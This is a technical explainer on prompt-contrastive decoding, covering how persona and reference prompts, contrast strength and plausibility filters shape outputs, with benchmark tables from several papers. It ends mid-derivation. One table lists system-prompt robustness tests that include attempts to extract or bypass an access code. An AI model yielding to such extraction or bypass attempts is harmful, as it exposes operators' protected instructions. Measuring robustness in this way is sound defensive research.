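# How the Wording of Persona and Reference Prompts Changes Contrastive Decoding

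## How one model is contrasted with itself under two prompts

Prompt-contrastive decoding generates text by running one large language model under two prompts at the same time. It compares the two sets of predictions for the next word and shifts the choice towards words that are more likely under the first prompt than under the second. People usually use it to make a model follow an instruction about its character or manner more firmly than it would with the instruction alone. The model itself does not change, so the steering depends on the wording of the two prompts and on one number that sets its strength.

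After a chat model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to be helpful, knowledgeable and accommodating, and those habits persist when a user wants something else. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model told to play a six-year-old child. When asked for the melting point of iron, it answers 1,538 degrees Celsius. A persona prompt, which tells the model who it is or what character trait it has, shifts the model's predictions in the right direction but often not far enough.

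A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, the token's logit, and a function named softmax turns the logits z into probabilities p:

p(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v)), with the sum running over every token v

Adding the same constant to all the logits does not change the probabilities. Dividing the logits by a number above one, called the temperature, makes the probabilities more even but keeps the tokens in the same order. The decoder then picks either the most likely token (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). In a chat model, the text that the probabilities are conditioned on usually begins with a system prompt, such as "You are a helpful assistant", which the operator places before the conversation.

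### One decoding step

The method runs one model on two contexts. One begins with the target prompt, whose influence the method amplifies, and the other begins with the reference prompt, whose influence it subtracts. The reference prompt may be empty. Both contexts continue with the user's message and the answer so far. At each step, the model makes one forward pass over each context, which produces the logits z_target and z_reference. For every token, the decoder subtracts the reference logit from the target logit, multiplies the difference by the contrast strength α, and adds the product to the target logit. Many versions then apply a plausibility filter, which removes tokens that are improbable under the target prompt. Softmax converts the remaining scores into probabilities, and the decoder picks one token and appends it to both contexts.

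The decoder adds each chosen token to both contexts. Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *PromptCD* that if the two answers grew separately, they would soon have nothing to do with each other, and subtracting one set of predictions from the other would be meaningless. But the shared text also affects the reference predictions. Suppose the target is a blunt critic and the reference a flatterer, and the decoder has just chosen "weak" in "Your essay is weak". The flatterer's context now contains that sentence too, so the reference logits reflect how a flatterer would continue a remark that no flatterer would have made. The two prompts may well differ most at the start of an answer and less further on.

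According to Dong and colleagues, running two passes instead of one about doubles the computation. Bi and colleagues found that each token took 1.79 times as long as in ordinary decoding with Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and 1.65 times as long with Llama-3-8B. The method also requires access to the logits, so Dong and colleagues tested open-weight models, which had 7 to 32 billion parameters. According to *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026), guidance of this kind is not widely used when running large language models.

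### The formula and its other notations

Dong and colleagues write the step as

p_α = softmax(z_target + α(z_target − z_reference))

At α = 0 this is ordinary decoding under the target prompt. Because softmax ignores constants, log-probabilities can replace logits throughout, and the score of a token w becomes

log p_target(w) + α[log p_target(w) − log p_reference(w)]

The bracket is the log-ratio. Without logarithms, the new probability of a token is proportional to p_target(w)^(1+α) / p_reference(w)^α.

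Other papers use the same rule with different symbols, and their numbers mislead anyone who compares them directly. Classifier-free guidance, a technique that began in image generation and that Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, carried over to language models, starts from the reference and walks towards the target:

log p_reference(w) + γ[log p_target(w) − log p_reference(w)]

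Collecting terms gives γ log p_target − (γ − 1) log p_reference, which is the main formula with γ = 1 + α. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary decoding under the target prompt, and γ = 0 gives the reference prompt's predictions.

PromptCD, the method of Bi and colleagues, uses γ for something else. Its score is log p_target − γ log p_reference. Taking a factor of 1 + α out of the main formula gives

(1 + α)[log p_target(w) − (α/(1 + α)) log p_reference(w)]

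so PromptCD's γ equals α/(1 + α). The factor in front affects only the temperature: sampling from PromptCD's scores is the same as sampling from the main formula at temperature 1 + α. Under greedy decoding the two agree exactly, since temperature does not change which token comes first.

| α in the main formula | γ in classifier-free guidance | γ in PromptCD | Temperature implied by PromptCD's form |
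|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.8 | 5 |

PromptCD's default of 0.5 is stronger than it looks, because it corresponds to α = 1 on the common scale. Bi and colleagues compared 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 0.5 scored best on all three of their measures. For honesty, the average multiple-choice score was 39.59 at 0.2, 46.84 at 0.5 and 44.87 at 0.8. These settings correspond to α = 0.25, 1 and 4, and with no values tested between 1 and 4, the results locate the best α only roughly. They are consistent with Dong and colleagues' advice to start with α between 0.5 and 1.

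Subtracting a model's logits under one prompt from its logits under another can change an answer that prompting alone does not. Bi and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B-Chat for the official language of the country of Marcellin Champagnat, a Frenchman, and supplied the false statement that the official language of France is English. A prompt to follow the supplied text raised the logit of "English" from 12.211 to 17.062 and lowered that of "French" from 19.266 to 17.578, but "French" still had the higher logit, by 0.516. Adding α times each logit's change to its new value would raise "English" by 4.851α and lower "French" by 1.688α, putting "English" ahead at any α above about 0.08.

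### One persona against three references

An invented example shows how much the result depends on the reference prompt. The target prompt describes a blunt critic, the answer so far reads "Your essay is", and only three tokens can follow. Under the target prompt, the model gives "great" a probability of 0.40, "weak" 0.45 and "long" 0.15. With α = 1, each token's new weight is its target probability squared, divided by its reference probability. Against an empty reference prompt, "weak" gets 0.45² / 0.20 = 1.01, "great" gets 0.36 and "long" gets 0.06. Dividing by the total of 1.43 gives "weak" a probability of 0.71. The other rows are calculated the same way.

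| Reference prompt | Reference probabilities (great / weak / long) | Result at α = 1 (great / weak / long) |
|---|---|---|
| Empty context | 0.45 / 0.20 / 0.35 | 0.25 / 0.71 / 0.04 |
| Neutral assistant | 0.70 / 0.10 / 0.20 | 0.10 / 0.86 / 0.05 |
| Flatterer | 0.90 / 0.02 / 0.08 | 0.02 / 0.96 / 0.03 |

The persona prompt is the same in every row, so only the reference prompt determines whether the probability of "weak" rises from 0.45 to 0.71, 0.86 or 0.96. The flatterer prompt makes "weak" very unlikely, and dividing by that small probability gives a large number. Changing the reference prompt therefore changes how strongly the method shifts the probabilities, even if α stays the same.

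The last row also shows a side effect. Under the critic, "great" was more than twice as likely as "long", but with the flatterer as reference, "long" becomes more likely, at 0.027 against 0.017. The flatterer seldom remarks on length, and the subtraction favours whatever the flatterer avoids, whether or not it relates to bluntness. In this example the reversal begins at an α of about 0.68. With the neutral assistant as reference it would take an α of about 3.6, and with the empty context it would never happen. Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, so an opposite persona (a reference that asks for the unwanted behaviour) has many more chances to produce such reversals. Experiments that compare references are needed to show how often these reversals matter.

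### What the log-ratio measures

The log-ratio has an exact interpretation in terms of probability. Suppose someone tosses a coin, draws the next token under the target prompt if it lands heads and under the reference prompt if it lands tails, and then shows only the token. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the target prompt produced it:

P(target | w) / P(reference | w) = [p_target(w) / p_reference(w)] × [P(target) / P(reference)]

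Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log-odds equal the log-ratio plus a constant that depends on the coin but not the token. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) sets out this identity for classifiers in general. With a fair coin, the constant is zero. In the example above, the critic writes "weak" with probability 0.45 and the assistant with probability 0.10, so the odds are 4.5 to 1 that "weak" came from the critic.

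The main formula therefore multiplies each token's target probability by those odds raised to the power α. The decoder behaves as though it had a classifier that recognises the target prompt, which is where the name classifier-free guidance comes from. Researchers in image generation had trained a separate classifier to recognise a label and used it to steer the generator towards it. Classifier-free guidance instead uses the generator itself as what Sanchez and colleagues call an "implicit classifier", through the relation P(c | x) ∝ P(x | c) / P(x), where c is the prompt and x the output. The denominator is the unprompted prediction. If that prediction is a fair average over everything that might have preceded the text, the ratio measures how probable the prompt is among all alternatives. If a specific reference prompt is used instead, the ratio compares the target prompt with that one alternative.

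Because both contexts contain the same answer tokens, the tokens' log-ratios add up to the log-likelihood ratio of the whole answer. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) uses this ratio as an upper limit on how well anyone could tell which of two system prompts had produced a response. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same rate of false alarms detects the right prompt more often. This strongly supports reading the ratio as a classifier of finished answers. A decoder, however, applies the ratio one token at a time and rescales the probabilities after each, so it does not draw whole answers in exact proportion to their odds.

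This classifier detects which prompt is in use, and it detects a trait only to the extent that the two prompts differ in that trait. Suppose the target prompt is "You are a blunt critic. Answer in two sentences" and the reference prompt is "You are a helpful assistant". A short answer is then evidence for the target, as a harsh one is, and a larger α makes answers both shorter and harsher. Dong and colleagues describe the difference of logits as a "persona delta", meaning what the target prompt contributes beyond the default assistant. This is accurate if "persona" covers everything in the prompt, including its length limits, formatting and choice of words. A prompt that names a trait also makes the trait's name more likely to appear in the output. Contrasting against such a prompt can suppress the trait's vocabulary but leave the behaviour largely in place, a failure called lexical leakage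 in this report.

Using near-identical prompts limits the differences that the contrast can reflect. In a chatbot experiment, Sanchez and colleagues used the model's standard system prompt as the reference, which ended with a request to "write an appropriate response". The target prompt was the same except that it ended "write a sad response". The ratio could therefore reflect only that change, and the method pushes the output both towards "sad" and away from "appropriate".

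### What the two prompts share

A token that is equally likely under both prompts has a log-ratio of zero, so its score is the same as under the target prompt alone. Instructions shared by both prompts roughly cancel in the same way. If both prompts ask for English and both contexts contain the same question, the subtraction removes the effect of the English and the question from the difference. That effect remains in z_target at its ordinary strength, and only what is left in the difference grows with α. The cancellation would be exact if the effects of the parts of a prompt simply added up in the logits. But a request for brevity may affect a critic differently than a flatterer, and the subtraction doesn't remove that discrepancy.

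PromptCD's notation makes this hard to see. Bi and colleagues write that the subtraction strongly dampens the scores of generic tokens, those with about equal probability under both prompts. In their formula, such a token does keep only (1 − γ) times its log-probability. But multiplying by 1 + α, as the conversion requires, restores the full value, so the damping comes from the extra temperature and not from any special treatment of generic tokens.

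*Surfacing Biases in Large Language Models using Contrastive Input Decoding* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2023) gives an early demonstration of the cancellation. Its method, Contrastive Input Decoding, was built to expose bias. It gives a model two inputs that differ in one detail and generates text that is likely after one and unlikely after the other. Like the later methods, it appends each new token to both contexts, so they differ only where the inputs do. One input began "An aspiring doctor failed her final residency placement interview at a big hospital because", and the other had "his" instead of "her". Under greedy decoding, flan-T5-large, a 780-million-parameter model, gave the same reason for both, that the applicant was too nervous. At the strongest contrast, it generated that the woman had worn the wrong outfit to her interview and that the man lacked the required skills and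 experience. The contrast removed the shared explanation and revealed an association with the pronoun that had not appeared under ordinary decoding.

Their rule multiplies a token's probability by exp(λΔ). It differs from the main formula only in that Δ is the difference between the two probabilities, not between their logarithms. A fall from 0.02 to 0.01 produces only a small Δ, but the same log-ratio as a fall from 0.8 to 0.4. The strengths of 5 and 50 in that paper therefore have no equivalent in α. Equal probabilities cancel under either rule.

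Yona and colleagues also used the method to measure how much a rewording matters. They swapped words for synonyms, added mostly irrelevant information or changed the meaning, and recorded the smallest λ that made the two continuations clearly different. Flan-T5-large was quite sensitive to changes in form. Although that model is small and old, the problem is inherent in the method, because the contrast amplifies any difference in phrasing between target and reference along with the trait.

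### Why the method needs a plausibility filter

Ratios are unreliable when both probabilities are tiny. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), which gave the field its name, reports an example from contrasting a large model with a small one under a single prompt. In a passage about Hawaii and Honolulu, where "1961" was a sensible continuation, the large model gave the nonsense token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the small model gave it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Although both probabilities were tiny, the log-ratio was 10.6, the highest of any token.

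Li and colleagues scored tokens by the log-ratio alone, which corresponds to a very large α. The main formula also includes the target's log-probability, which gives some protection against very unlikely tokens. With the same numbers, "NetMessage" has a harmless weight of about 0.0001 at α = 1, but a weight of about 4 at α = 2. A token that is equally likely under both distributions has a weight equal to its probability, so at most 1. One model's distributions under two prompts will usually differ less than those of a large and a small model, but the tail contains tens of thousands of tokens, and choosing a single bad one can derail an answer.

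The remedy of Li and colleagues was to keep a token only if

p_target(w) ≥ β × (probability of the likeliest token under the target)

and to give every other token a score of minus infinity. (They write α for this threshold β, and Bi and colleagues write λ.) They set it to 0.1. The rule also repairs an opposite error. After "unic", both of their models gave the ending "orn" a probability near 0.99, so its log-ratio was almost zero and worse endings scored higher. With the threshold at 0.1, any token above about 91% leaves no competitor in the running, and the contrast has no say. More recent work keeps the device: *LoopCD* (2026), which contrasts stages of computation inside one model, applies the filter for the same reason and reports a threshold of 0.1 for the methods it compares itself with.

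Bi and colleagues tested what happens without it. They gave models factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, along with passages that contradicted what the models remembered. In the target prompt they asked for answers from the passage, and in the reference prompt for answers from memory. They then counted the share of outputs that contained either the passage's answer or the remembered one. An output with neither is probably gibberish or made up, so this share measures whether the model still produces usable answers, not whether it followed the target prompt.

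| Model | Ordinary decoding | Contrast with filter | Contrast without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 78.9% | 77.8% | 30.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 83.7% | 85.5% | 53.8% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 92.4% | 91.7% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.8% | 89.8% | 62.4% |

The contrast lowered the share by 27 to 47 points without the filter and hardly at all with it. The models are small and the prompts concern sources of knowledge, not personas. The failure should still carry over to persona prompts, because it comes from the arithmetic on improbable tokens, but its size may differ. If the decoder samples, PromptCD's form at 0.5 implies a temperature of 2, which makes improbable tokens even more likely, and the test does not separate that effect from the effect of the subtraction. The main formula may be less fragile at α = 1 and low temperature, since Dong and colleagues, who present it without a plausibility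 filter, obtained gains on several benchmarks at temperature 0.

The filter uses only the probabilities under the target prompt, so the reference can reorder the candidates that the persona prompt makes plausible but cannot add any. If a persona description doesn't raise a blunt word to at least a tenth of the most likely word's probability, no choice of reference will make the model produce it. The filter also doesn't prevent the side effect in the three-token example, because "long" has a third of the probability of "weak" under the critic prompt and passes easily.

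The filter can also distort an evaluation. For models that describe images, *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) argues that the filter alone removes so many candidates that sampling becomes close to greedy decoding, which suits those tasks better, and that researchers then credit the improvement to the contrast. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) runs the appropriate control, sampling with the filter on and no contrast term, and compares it with greedy decoding, plain sampling and the full method. The objection doesn't apply to experiments that use greedy decoding throughout, because the most likely token always passes the filter, so the filter alone changes nothing. In experiments that use sampling, a gain over unfiltered sampling may come entirely from the filter rather than the reference prompt.

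## An empty context or a neutral assistant as the reference

The simplest reference prompt is no prompt, but this can mean deleting different parts of a chat model's context. The context may contain a system prompt describing a persona, then the user's question, then the answer so far. An experimenter can delete everything before the answer, delete the persona and keep the question, or keep only the last token before the answer. The usual alternative is to replace the persona with a default assistant prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant". The choice of reference determines which parts of the target prompt are amplified by α.

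### Deleting the whole prompt

Classifier-free guidance uses the model without the prompt as its reference, so the log-ratio measures everything the prompt contributes, including its topic. Sanchez and colleagues listed the tokens that the subtraction raised and lowered most at each step for the prompt "The dragon flew over Paris, France". The raised tokens included "dragon", "Cathedral" and "skyline", and the lowered tokens included "1913", "Queensland" and "hostages". Because the prompt describes no speaker, the contrast could amplify only its subject matter.

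Contrasting with an empty context helps when a model tends to drift from its prompt. In 2023, Sanchez and colleagues tested 15 models on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, and all of them improved at a contrast strength of α = 0.5. LLaMA-7B rose from 73.6% to 81.3%. All 15 got slightly worse on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to, and Sanchez and colleagues could not explain why. Stronger contrast reduced accuracy in programming. CodeGen-350M, a small code model, solved 11.0% of problems on the first attempt with ordinary decoding, 11.8% at α = 0.1 and only 8.6% at α = 1.

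For a persona, deleting the question along with the persona creates a difficulty that a little algebra makes clear. Let s be the persona prompt and u the user's question. With the answer so far present in every term, the log-ratio against an empty context splits exactly into two parts:

log p(w | s, u) − log p(w) = [log p(w | s, u) − log p(w | u)] + [log p(w | u) − log p(w)]

The bracket containing s is what the persona adds when the question is already in the context, and the other bracket is what the question adds by itself. The decoder multiplies both by α, so it pushes the model towards the persona and towards answering the question, and these two effects can conflict.

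In an example with invented numbers, a model playing a six-year-old is asked for the melting point of iron. Its answer begins "It's", and the next token is "really" with probability 0.50, "1,538" with 0.45 or "a" with 0.05. If the reference keeps the question and drops the persona, it might give these tokens probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05. At α = 1, the contrast then raises "really" to 0.90, as intended. If the reference drops the question too, "It's" could begin almost any sentence, and the probabilities might be 0.10, 0.001 and 0.899. The reference probability of "really" has not changed, but "1,538" is now 450 times as likely under the target as under the reference. The contrast raises "1,538" to 0.99, so the model gives the exact figure despite the child persona. The plausibility filter would not prevent this, because both tokens are likely under the target prompt.

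### Deleting only the personal context

*Context Steering* (He, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) keeps the question in both contexts and removes only a sentence about the user, such as "I am a toddler", from the reference. It multiplies the resulting difference in logits by a number λ, which is the same as α. At λ = −1 the sentence has no influence, and at λ = 0 the model decodes normally with the sentence in place. When the paper restates the method in terms of probabilities, it starts from the reference, so the exponent λ in that formula corresponds to 1 + α. The sentence describes the user rather than the model, but the arithmetic would be the same for a persona prompt.

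When Llama-2-7B-Chat was asked to explain Newton's second law, the toddler sentence had a stronger effect at higher λ. At λ = −1 the answer contained the formula F = ma and an example with two cars. At λ = 0 it described pushing a toy car, and at λ = 3 it included giggling and addressed the user as "you little TODDLER".

He et al. also asked 15 people to rate how personal 70 film descriptions were on a scale from 1 to 5. They had deliberately paired films with unsuitable tastes, such as *Blade Runner 2049* for someone who enjoys comedies. Ratings rose as λ increased from −1 to 3, with a rank correlation of 0.67. The participants rated only personalisation, and a description can be personal without being good. At the strongest setting, the model began its *Blade Runner* answer by explaining what comedy films involve, then tried to find humour in a serious film. On OpenbookQA, a set of science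 questions, accuracy fell by at most 4.6% at λ = 3, so the method did little damage to factual answers in general.

As the comedy answer shows, this reference doesn't cancel the subject that the deleted sentence introduces, so the contrast amplifies the subject along with the preference. He et al. give the example "I am of low STEM proficiency", which makes every sentence about science and engineering more likely and also lowers the level of the explanation. When they use the method in reverse, to infer how strongly a context influenced a text, they therefore recommend using "I am of high STEM proficiency" as the reference instead of an empty context. The subject then appears in both prompts and cancels, which is an argument for using an opposite persona.

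### Keeping only the last token

Li and colleagues contrast a large model with a small one, and they handicapped the small model by giving it only the last token of the prompt. Without the rest of the prompt, the small model cannot stay on topic, so subtracting its predictions favours text that does. Sanchez and colleagues used nearly the same reference in their benchmarks, where the "unconditional" context starts at the last token of the prompt. One token carries little information about the topic or the task, so this is close to deleting the whole prompt.

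Using GPT-2 XL as the large model, Li and colleagues asked people to compare text produced when the small model saw only the last token of the prompt with text produced when it saw the full prompt. For coherence, 42.4% of the judgements favoured the last-token version, 40.4% favoured the full-prompt version and the rest were ties. For fluency, the figures were 36.4% and 35.4%. Li and colleagues conclude that showing the small model the full prompt is slightly harmful, but margins of two points and one point hardly support a preference for either version.

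The result also provides little evidence about contrasting prompts within one model, because the two models still differed in size when both saw the full prompt. If a single model sees the same prompt on both sides, every log-ratio is zero. Li and colleagues point out that using one model and shortening only the reference's context gives an older method from dialogue systems, which favors replies with high mutual information with the prompt, meaning replies that the prompt makes much more likely. That method rewards relevance, but it can distinguish relevant replies in character from relevant replies out of character only through whatever the persona adds to the prompt.

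### Chat models without a system prompt

Most persona prompts sit in the system prompt, so the natural empty reference for a chat model is the user's question with no system prompt. The model still answers as an assistant under this reference, because post-training gives it that manner of answering whether or not a prompt describes it.

The chat template, the code that assembles messages into the model's input, can add a system prompt that the caller didn't write. If the caller supplies no system message, the template published with Qwen2.5 inserts one introducing the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud. Llama 3.1's template adds only the model's knowledge cut-off and a date. An experimenter who removes the system prompt from Qwen2.5 but leaves the template unchanged is therefore subtracting a default assistant prompt, even though the code appears to specify an empty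 one. Base models, such as the GPT-2 and LLaMA models in the 2023 benchmarks, have not been post-trained as assistants, so their predictions from an empty context are closer to text in general.

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran the main experiments with this kind of reference in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*. They wanted models to follow the rules in a system prompt even when the user's messages ignore or attack them. The reference omits the whole system prompt in one variant and only the detailed rules in another, which they used only on a test named S-RuLES. They kept the plausibility filter at 0.1 and applied the contrast to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, both as Meta released it and after they trained it further to follow system prompts. The table gives the percentage of test cases that each version passed.

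| Test | Released model | Released model with contrast | Further-trained model | Further-trained model with contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten requests, some conflicting with the system prompt | 47.3 | 57.7 | 66.9 | 68.2 |
| Conversations with distracting examples of other tasks | 61.9 | 78.8 | 81.0 | 83.9 |
| Rules under pressure from the user (S-RuLES) | 54.9 | 64.0 | 83.2 | 86.6 |
| Attempts to extract or bypass an access code | 55.5 | 61.0 | 78.5 | 79.7 |
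| Length and format constraints | 66.2 | 77.2 | 83.8 | 85.1 |

The released model gained between 5.5 and 16.9 points. The further-trained model gained at most 3.4 points, perhaps because training had already taught it much of what the contrast adds. Mu and colleagues suggest that the contrast amplifies an existing mechanism in the model for prioritizing system prompts.

The size of the gains is uncertain for two reasons. First, Mu and colleagues say the contrast works well in the strongest configuration for each benchmark, and choosing the best setting on the test itself tends to inflate a method's results. Second, their text reports little or no improvement on S-RuLES, but their table shows a gain of 9.1 points for the released model. This mismatch may have arisen because only one of the two reference variants helped.

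The tests concern rules more than character. Mu and colleagues count an instruction as a guardrail only if a judge can objectively pass or fail the answer, so "respond only in English" qualifies and a general request to be humorous does not. An empty system prompt evidently works as a reference for enforcing rules, but it may not work as well for a trait such as bluntness, because a trait affects word choice throughout an answer, while a rule often applies at only a few points.

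### What a default assistant prompt subtracts

Replacing the empty system prompt with a default assistant prompt d changes the log-ratio by a definite amount:

log p(w | s, u) − log p(w | d, u) = [log p(w | s, u) − log p(w | u)] − [log p(w | d, u) − log p(w | u)]

The bracket containing s is the log-ratio against an empty system prompt, as in Context Steering. The bracket containing d is the change in log-probability from adding "You are a helpful assistant" to a context that has only the question. If a chat model answers in nearly the same way with and without those words, that bracket is close to zero and the two references are nearly interchangeable.

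The default prompt is usually chosen because it represents the habits of post-training, which the persona has to overcome. But the same post-trained model reads both contexts, so its habits are present in both and affect the log-ratio only where the persona prompt has already weakened them. Suppose the assistant gives "1,538" a probability of 0.80 and the child persona still gives it 0.70, while "hot" goes from 0.01 to 0.05. At α = 1 the weights are 0.61 for "1,538" and 0.25 for "hot", so the number still leads. At α = 2 they are 0.54 and 1.25, so "hot" leads. The number loses its lead mainly because the persona raised the probability of "hot" fivefold, and only slightly because it lowered the number's own probability.

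A plausibility filter with a threshold of 0.1 would have removed "hot", so the lack of a filter may help Dong and colleagues' method produce behaviour far from a model's usual answers.

The earliest test with a default prompt as the reference is the "sad response" experiment, also from Sanchez and colleagues. It is easy to confuse with their test of the empty reference, which appears in the same paper. They used GPT4All-J, a chatbot from 2023, and combined 25 altered versions of its standard system prompt with 46 user prompts. For each pair of answers, they drew the contrast strength, α, at random from six values. People compared the answers blind, casting 611 votes. At α = 2, the best setting, 75% preferred the contrasted answer for following the system prompt. The vote on relevance to the user's question was about even, at 52%, and relevance began to suffer only from α = 3 upwards. If the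 votes were spread evenly over the six strengths, each figure rests on about a hundred votes, so the exact peak is doubtful, but the preference at α = 2 is too large to be chance.

### Constraints and simulated students

Dong and colleagues provided the broadest evidence for the default reference in January 2026, with tests on five open chat models. One test uses IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as "use no commas" or "write at least 300 words". They used GPT-4o to move the constraints into a system prompt and leave the task as the user's message. In another test, the model solves school mathematics problems while playing either a weak or a strong student, and lower accuracy counts as better for the weak student. The table shows the percentage correct at α = 0, 1 and 2, using strict accuracy for IFEval.

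| Model | IFEval constraints | Weak student | Strong student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 63.8 / 65.0 / 60.3 | 88.0 / 46.5 / 30.0 | 91.0 / 89.5 / 83.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 66.9 / 68.0 / 61.0 | 91.0 / 31.5 / 11.0 | 92.5 / 90.0 / 75.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 68.3 / 70.4 / 65.6 | 94.5 / 44.5 / 21.5 | 95.0 / 96.5 / 83.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8 / 80.3 / 76.7 | 43.0 / 12.5 / 12.5 | 83.5 / 75.5 / 65.5 |
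| Olmo-3.1-32B | 78.9 / 81.5 / 73.9 | 19.0 / 13.0 / 10.5 | 89.0 / 88.0 / 81.5 |

On IFEval, every model improved at α = 1. Llama-3.1-8B gained 8.5 points, while the other four gained between 1.1 and 2.5. Dong and colleagues report an average gain of 5.2 points, but the scores in their table give an average gain of 3.1, or 1.7 without Llama. At α = 2, every model except Llama did worse than with no contrast. So for instructions that an assistant would follow anyway, contrasting with the assistant helps a little, but too strong a contrast makes the results worse.

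The effect on the weak student is much larger. When told to play a student who struggles with maths, Qwen-2.5-14B still solved 91% of the problems, almost as many as when it played a strong student. The contrast lowered this to 31.5% at α = 1 and 11% at α = 2. The prompt had evidently shifted the model's predictions slightly in the right direction, which gave the contrast something to amplify, but not enough to change its answers. For Olmo-3.1-32B, the prompt alone lowered the score to 19%, so not all models have the problem that the method corrects.

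A model can also get sums wrong because the decoding has damaged it, and a score that rewards errors doesn't distinguish damage from acting. The strong student is a rough check, since damage should affect both roles. For Qwen-2.5-14B, the strong student lost 2.5 points at α = 1 while the weak one lost 59.5, so damage accounts for little of the change. At α = 2 the strong student's accuracy had fallen from 92.5% to 75.5%, and damage may also explain a substantial part of the weak student's further decline. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy as a weak student was no lower at α = 2 than at α = 1, but its accuracy as a strong student fell another 10 points, so the extra strength harmed the strong student without making the weak one any weaker. Even at α = 1, the test doesn't show whether the mistakes are those a struggling pupil would make, since gibberish would earn the best possible score.

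The choice of reference may also help explain the strong student's decline. A strong student and a helpful assistant should agree on the answer to a sum, and where they agree the log-ratio is near zero. Contrastive decoding then amplifies the differences between how a student and an assistant talk, along with small accidental differences between the two prompts. At α = 2, this may be enough to disrupt the model's working on a problem it can solve.

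### Whether the default assistant is neutral

"You are a helpful assistant" assigns the model a role, so it is a persona prompt like any other. The standard prompt of GPT4All-J is closer to neutral because it introduces a question, a task or a conversation without naming a character. Experimenters may describe both as the default. Dong and colleagues describe their default as "You are a helpful assistant", but the example they print for IFEval has "You are a helpful and harmless assistant". The constraint prompt beside it opens with "You are a helpful assistant", so "harmless" appears only on the side that the decoder subtracts. This probably makes no difference to counting commas, but it could matter when the persona is rude or reckless.

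The assistant's behaviour is a stronger reason to doubt its neutrality. Dong and colleagues found that the best α depends on how far the requested behaviour is from the character that post-training gives the model. The best α was between 0.5 and 1 for formatting constraints, and between 1 and 2 for behaviour that conflicts with helping, such as refusing off-topic questions. If the reference had no character, we would have no reason to expect this pattern.

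Their measurements suggest where the assistant falls on a scale of reading level. They asked models to write essays as people of different ages and scored the essays by Flesch–Kincaid grade, an estimate of the American school year needed to understand a text. These are the results for four of the eight prompts given to Qwen-2.5-14B.

| Persona | Intended grade | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
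| Six-year-old child | 2 | 8.2 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| Twelve-year-old pupil | 7 | 12.9 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| Eighteen-year-old pupil | 12 | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| College graduate | 16 | 16.1 | 15.5 | 15.2 |

All eight prompts, including those for the graduate, produced simpler text at α = 2 than at α = 0. If the default assistant wrote at a level between the child's and the graduate's, subtracting it should have made the child's text simpler and the graduate's more complex. The results are consistent with an assistant that writes at least as elaborately as the graduate. Alternatively, strong contrast may simplify prose whatever the reference, which an experiment with only one reference cannot rule out.

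The eighteen-year-old persona's essays went from about two grades too hard to about three grades too easy. The decoder has no information about the intended grade; it only moves away from the assistant in the direction the persona prompt indicates, and α sets how far. At α = 2, the twelve-year-old's essays were at the right level, but the six-year-old's were still far too difficult. A single α with a default reference therefore doesn't give different personas the same accuracy, even for one model and one trait.

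### Comparing the two references

None of these studies compares an empty reference with a default assistant while keeping everything else equal. Mu and colleagues, like He and colleagues, deleted text without trying an assistant prompt in its place. Dong and colleagues used the default prompt and, in one other experiment, an opposite persona, but never an empty context. Sanchez and colleagues used an unprompted reference for their benchmarks and a default prompt for their chatbot, but the models and measures of success also differed.

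The closest thing to a comparison of the two references comes from separate experiments by Mu and colleagues and Dong and colleagues. Both tested the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a version of IFEval with the constraints moved into the system prompt. Mu and colleagues used a reference with no system prompt, and the model's score rose from 66.2% to 77.2%. Dong and colleagues used a default assistant prompt, and the score rose from 71.8% to 80.3%. The gains of 11.0 and 8.5 points are similar, as the algebra predicts for a chat model that behaves like an assistant with or without being told to. They don't show that deleting the prompt is better, because the two groups reworded the benchmark separately and only Mu and colleagues used a plausibility filter. Mu and colleagues' result may also be the best of several strengths, while Dong and colleagues' result is for α = 1.

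A fair test would use one model and one set of persona prompts, check what the chat template inserts, and try several values of α for each reference, because the reference changes how strongly a given α acts. A check that needs less compute could come first. For a fixed answer and a fixed α, the two references give scores that differ only by α times the bracket containing d, and an experimenter can measure that bracket by running the model on the same questions with and without "You are a helpful assistant". If the bracket is negligible for the tokens that pass the filter, the choice between the two references can hardly affect the output.

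## An opposite persona as the reference

To make a model more blunt, an experimenter might subtract a flatterer persona. To keep an assistant within its field, they might subtract a persona that answers everything. An opposite persona is appealing because it gives a larger log-ratio on the intended behaviour, as with the word "weak" in the invented example of the blunt critic.

A little algebra shows what the change of reference adds. Let s be the target prompt, d the default assistant prompt and o the opposite persona. The question and the answer so far are the same in every term, so they can be left out:

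log p(w | s) − log p(w | o) = [log p(w | s) − log p(w | d)] + [log p(w | d) − log p(w | o)]

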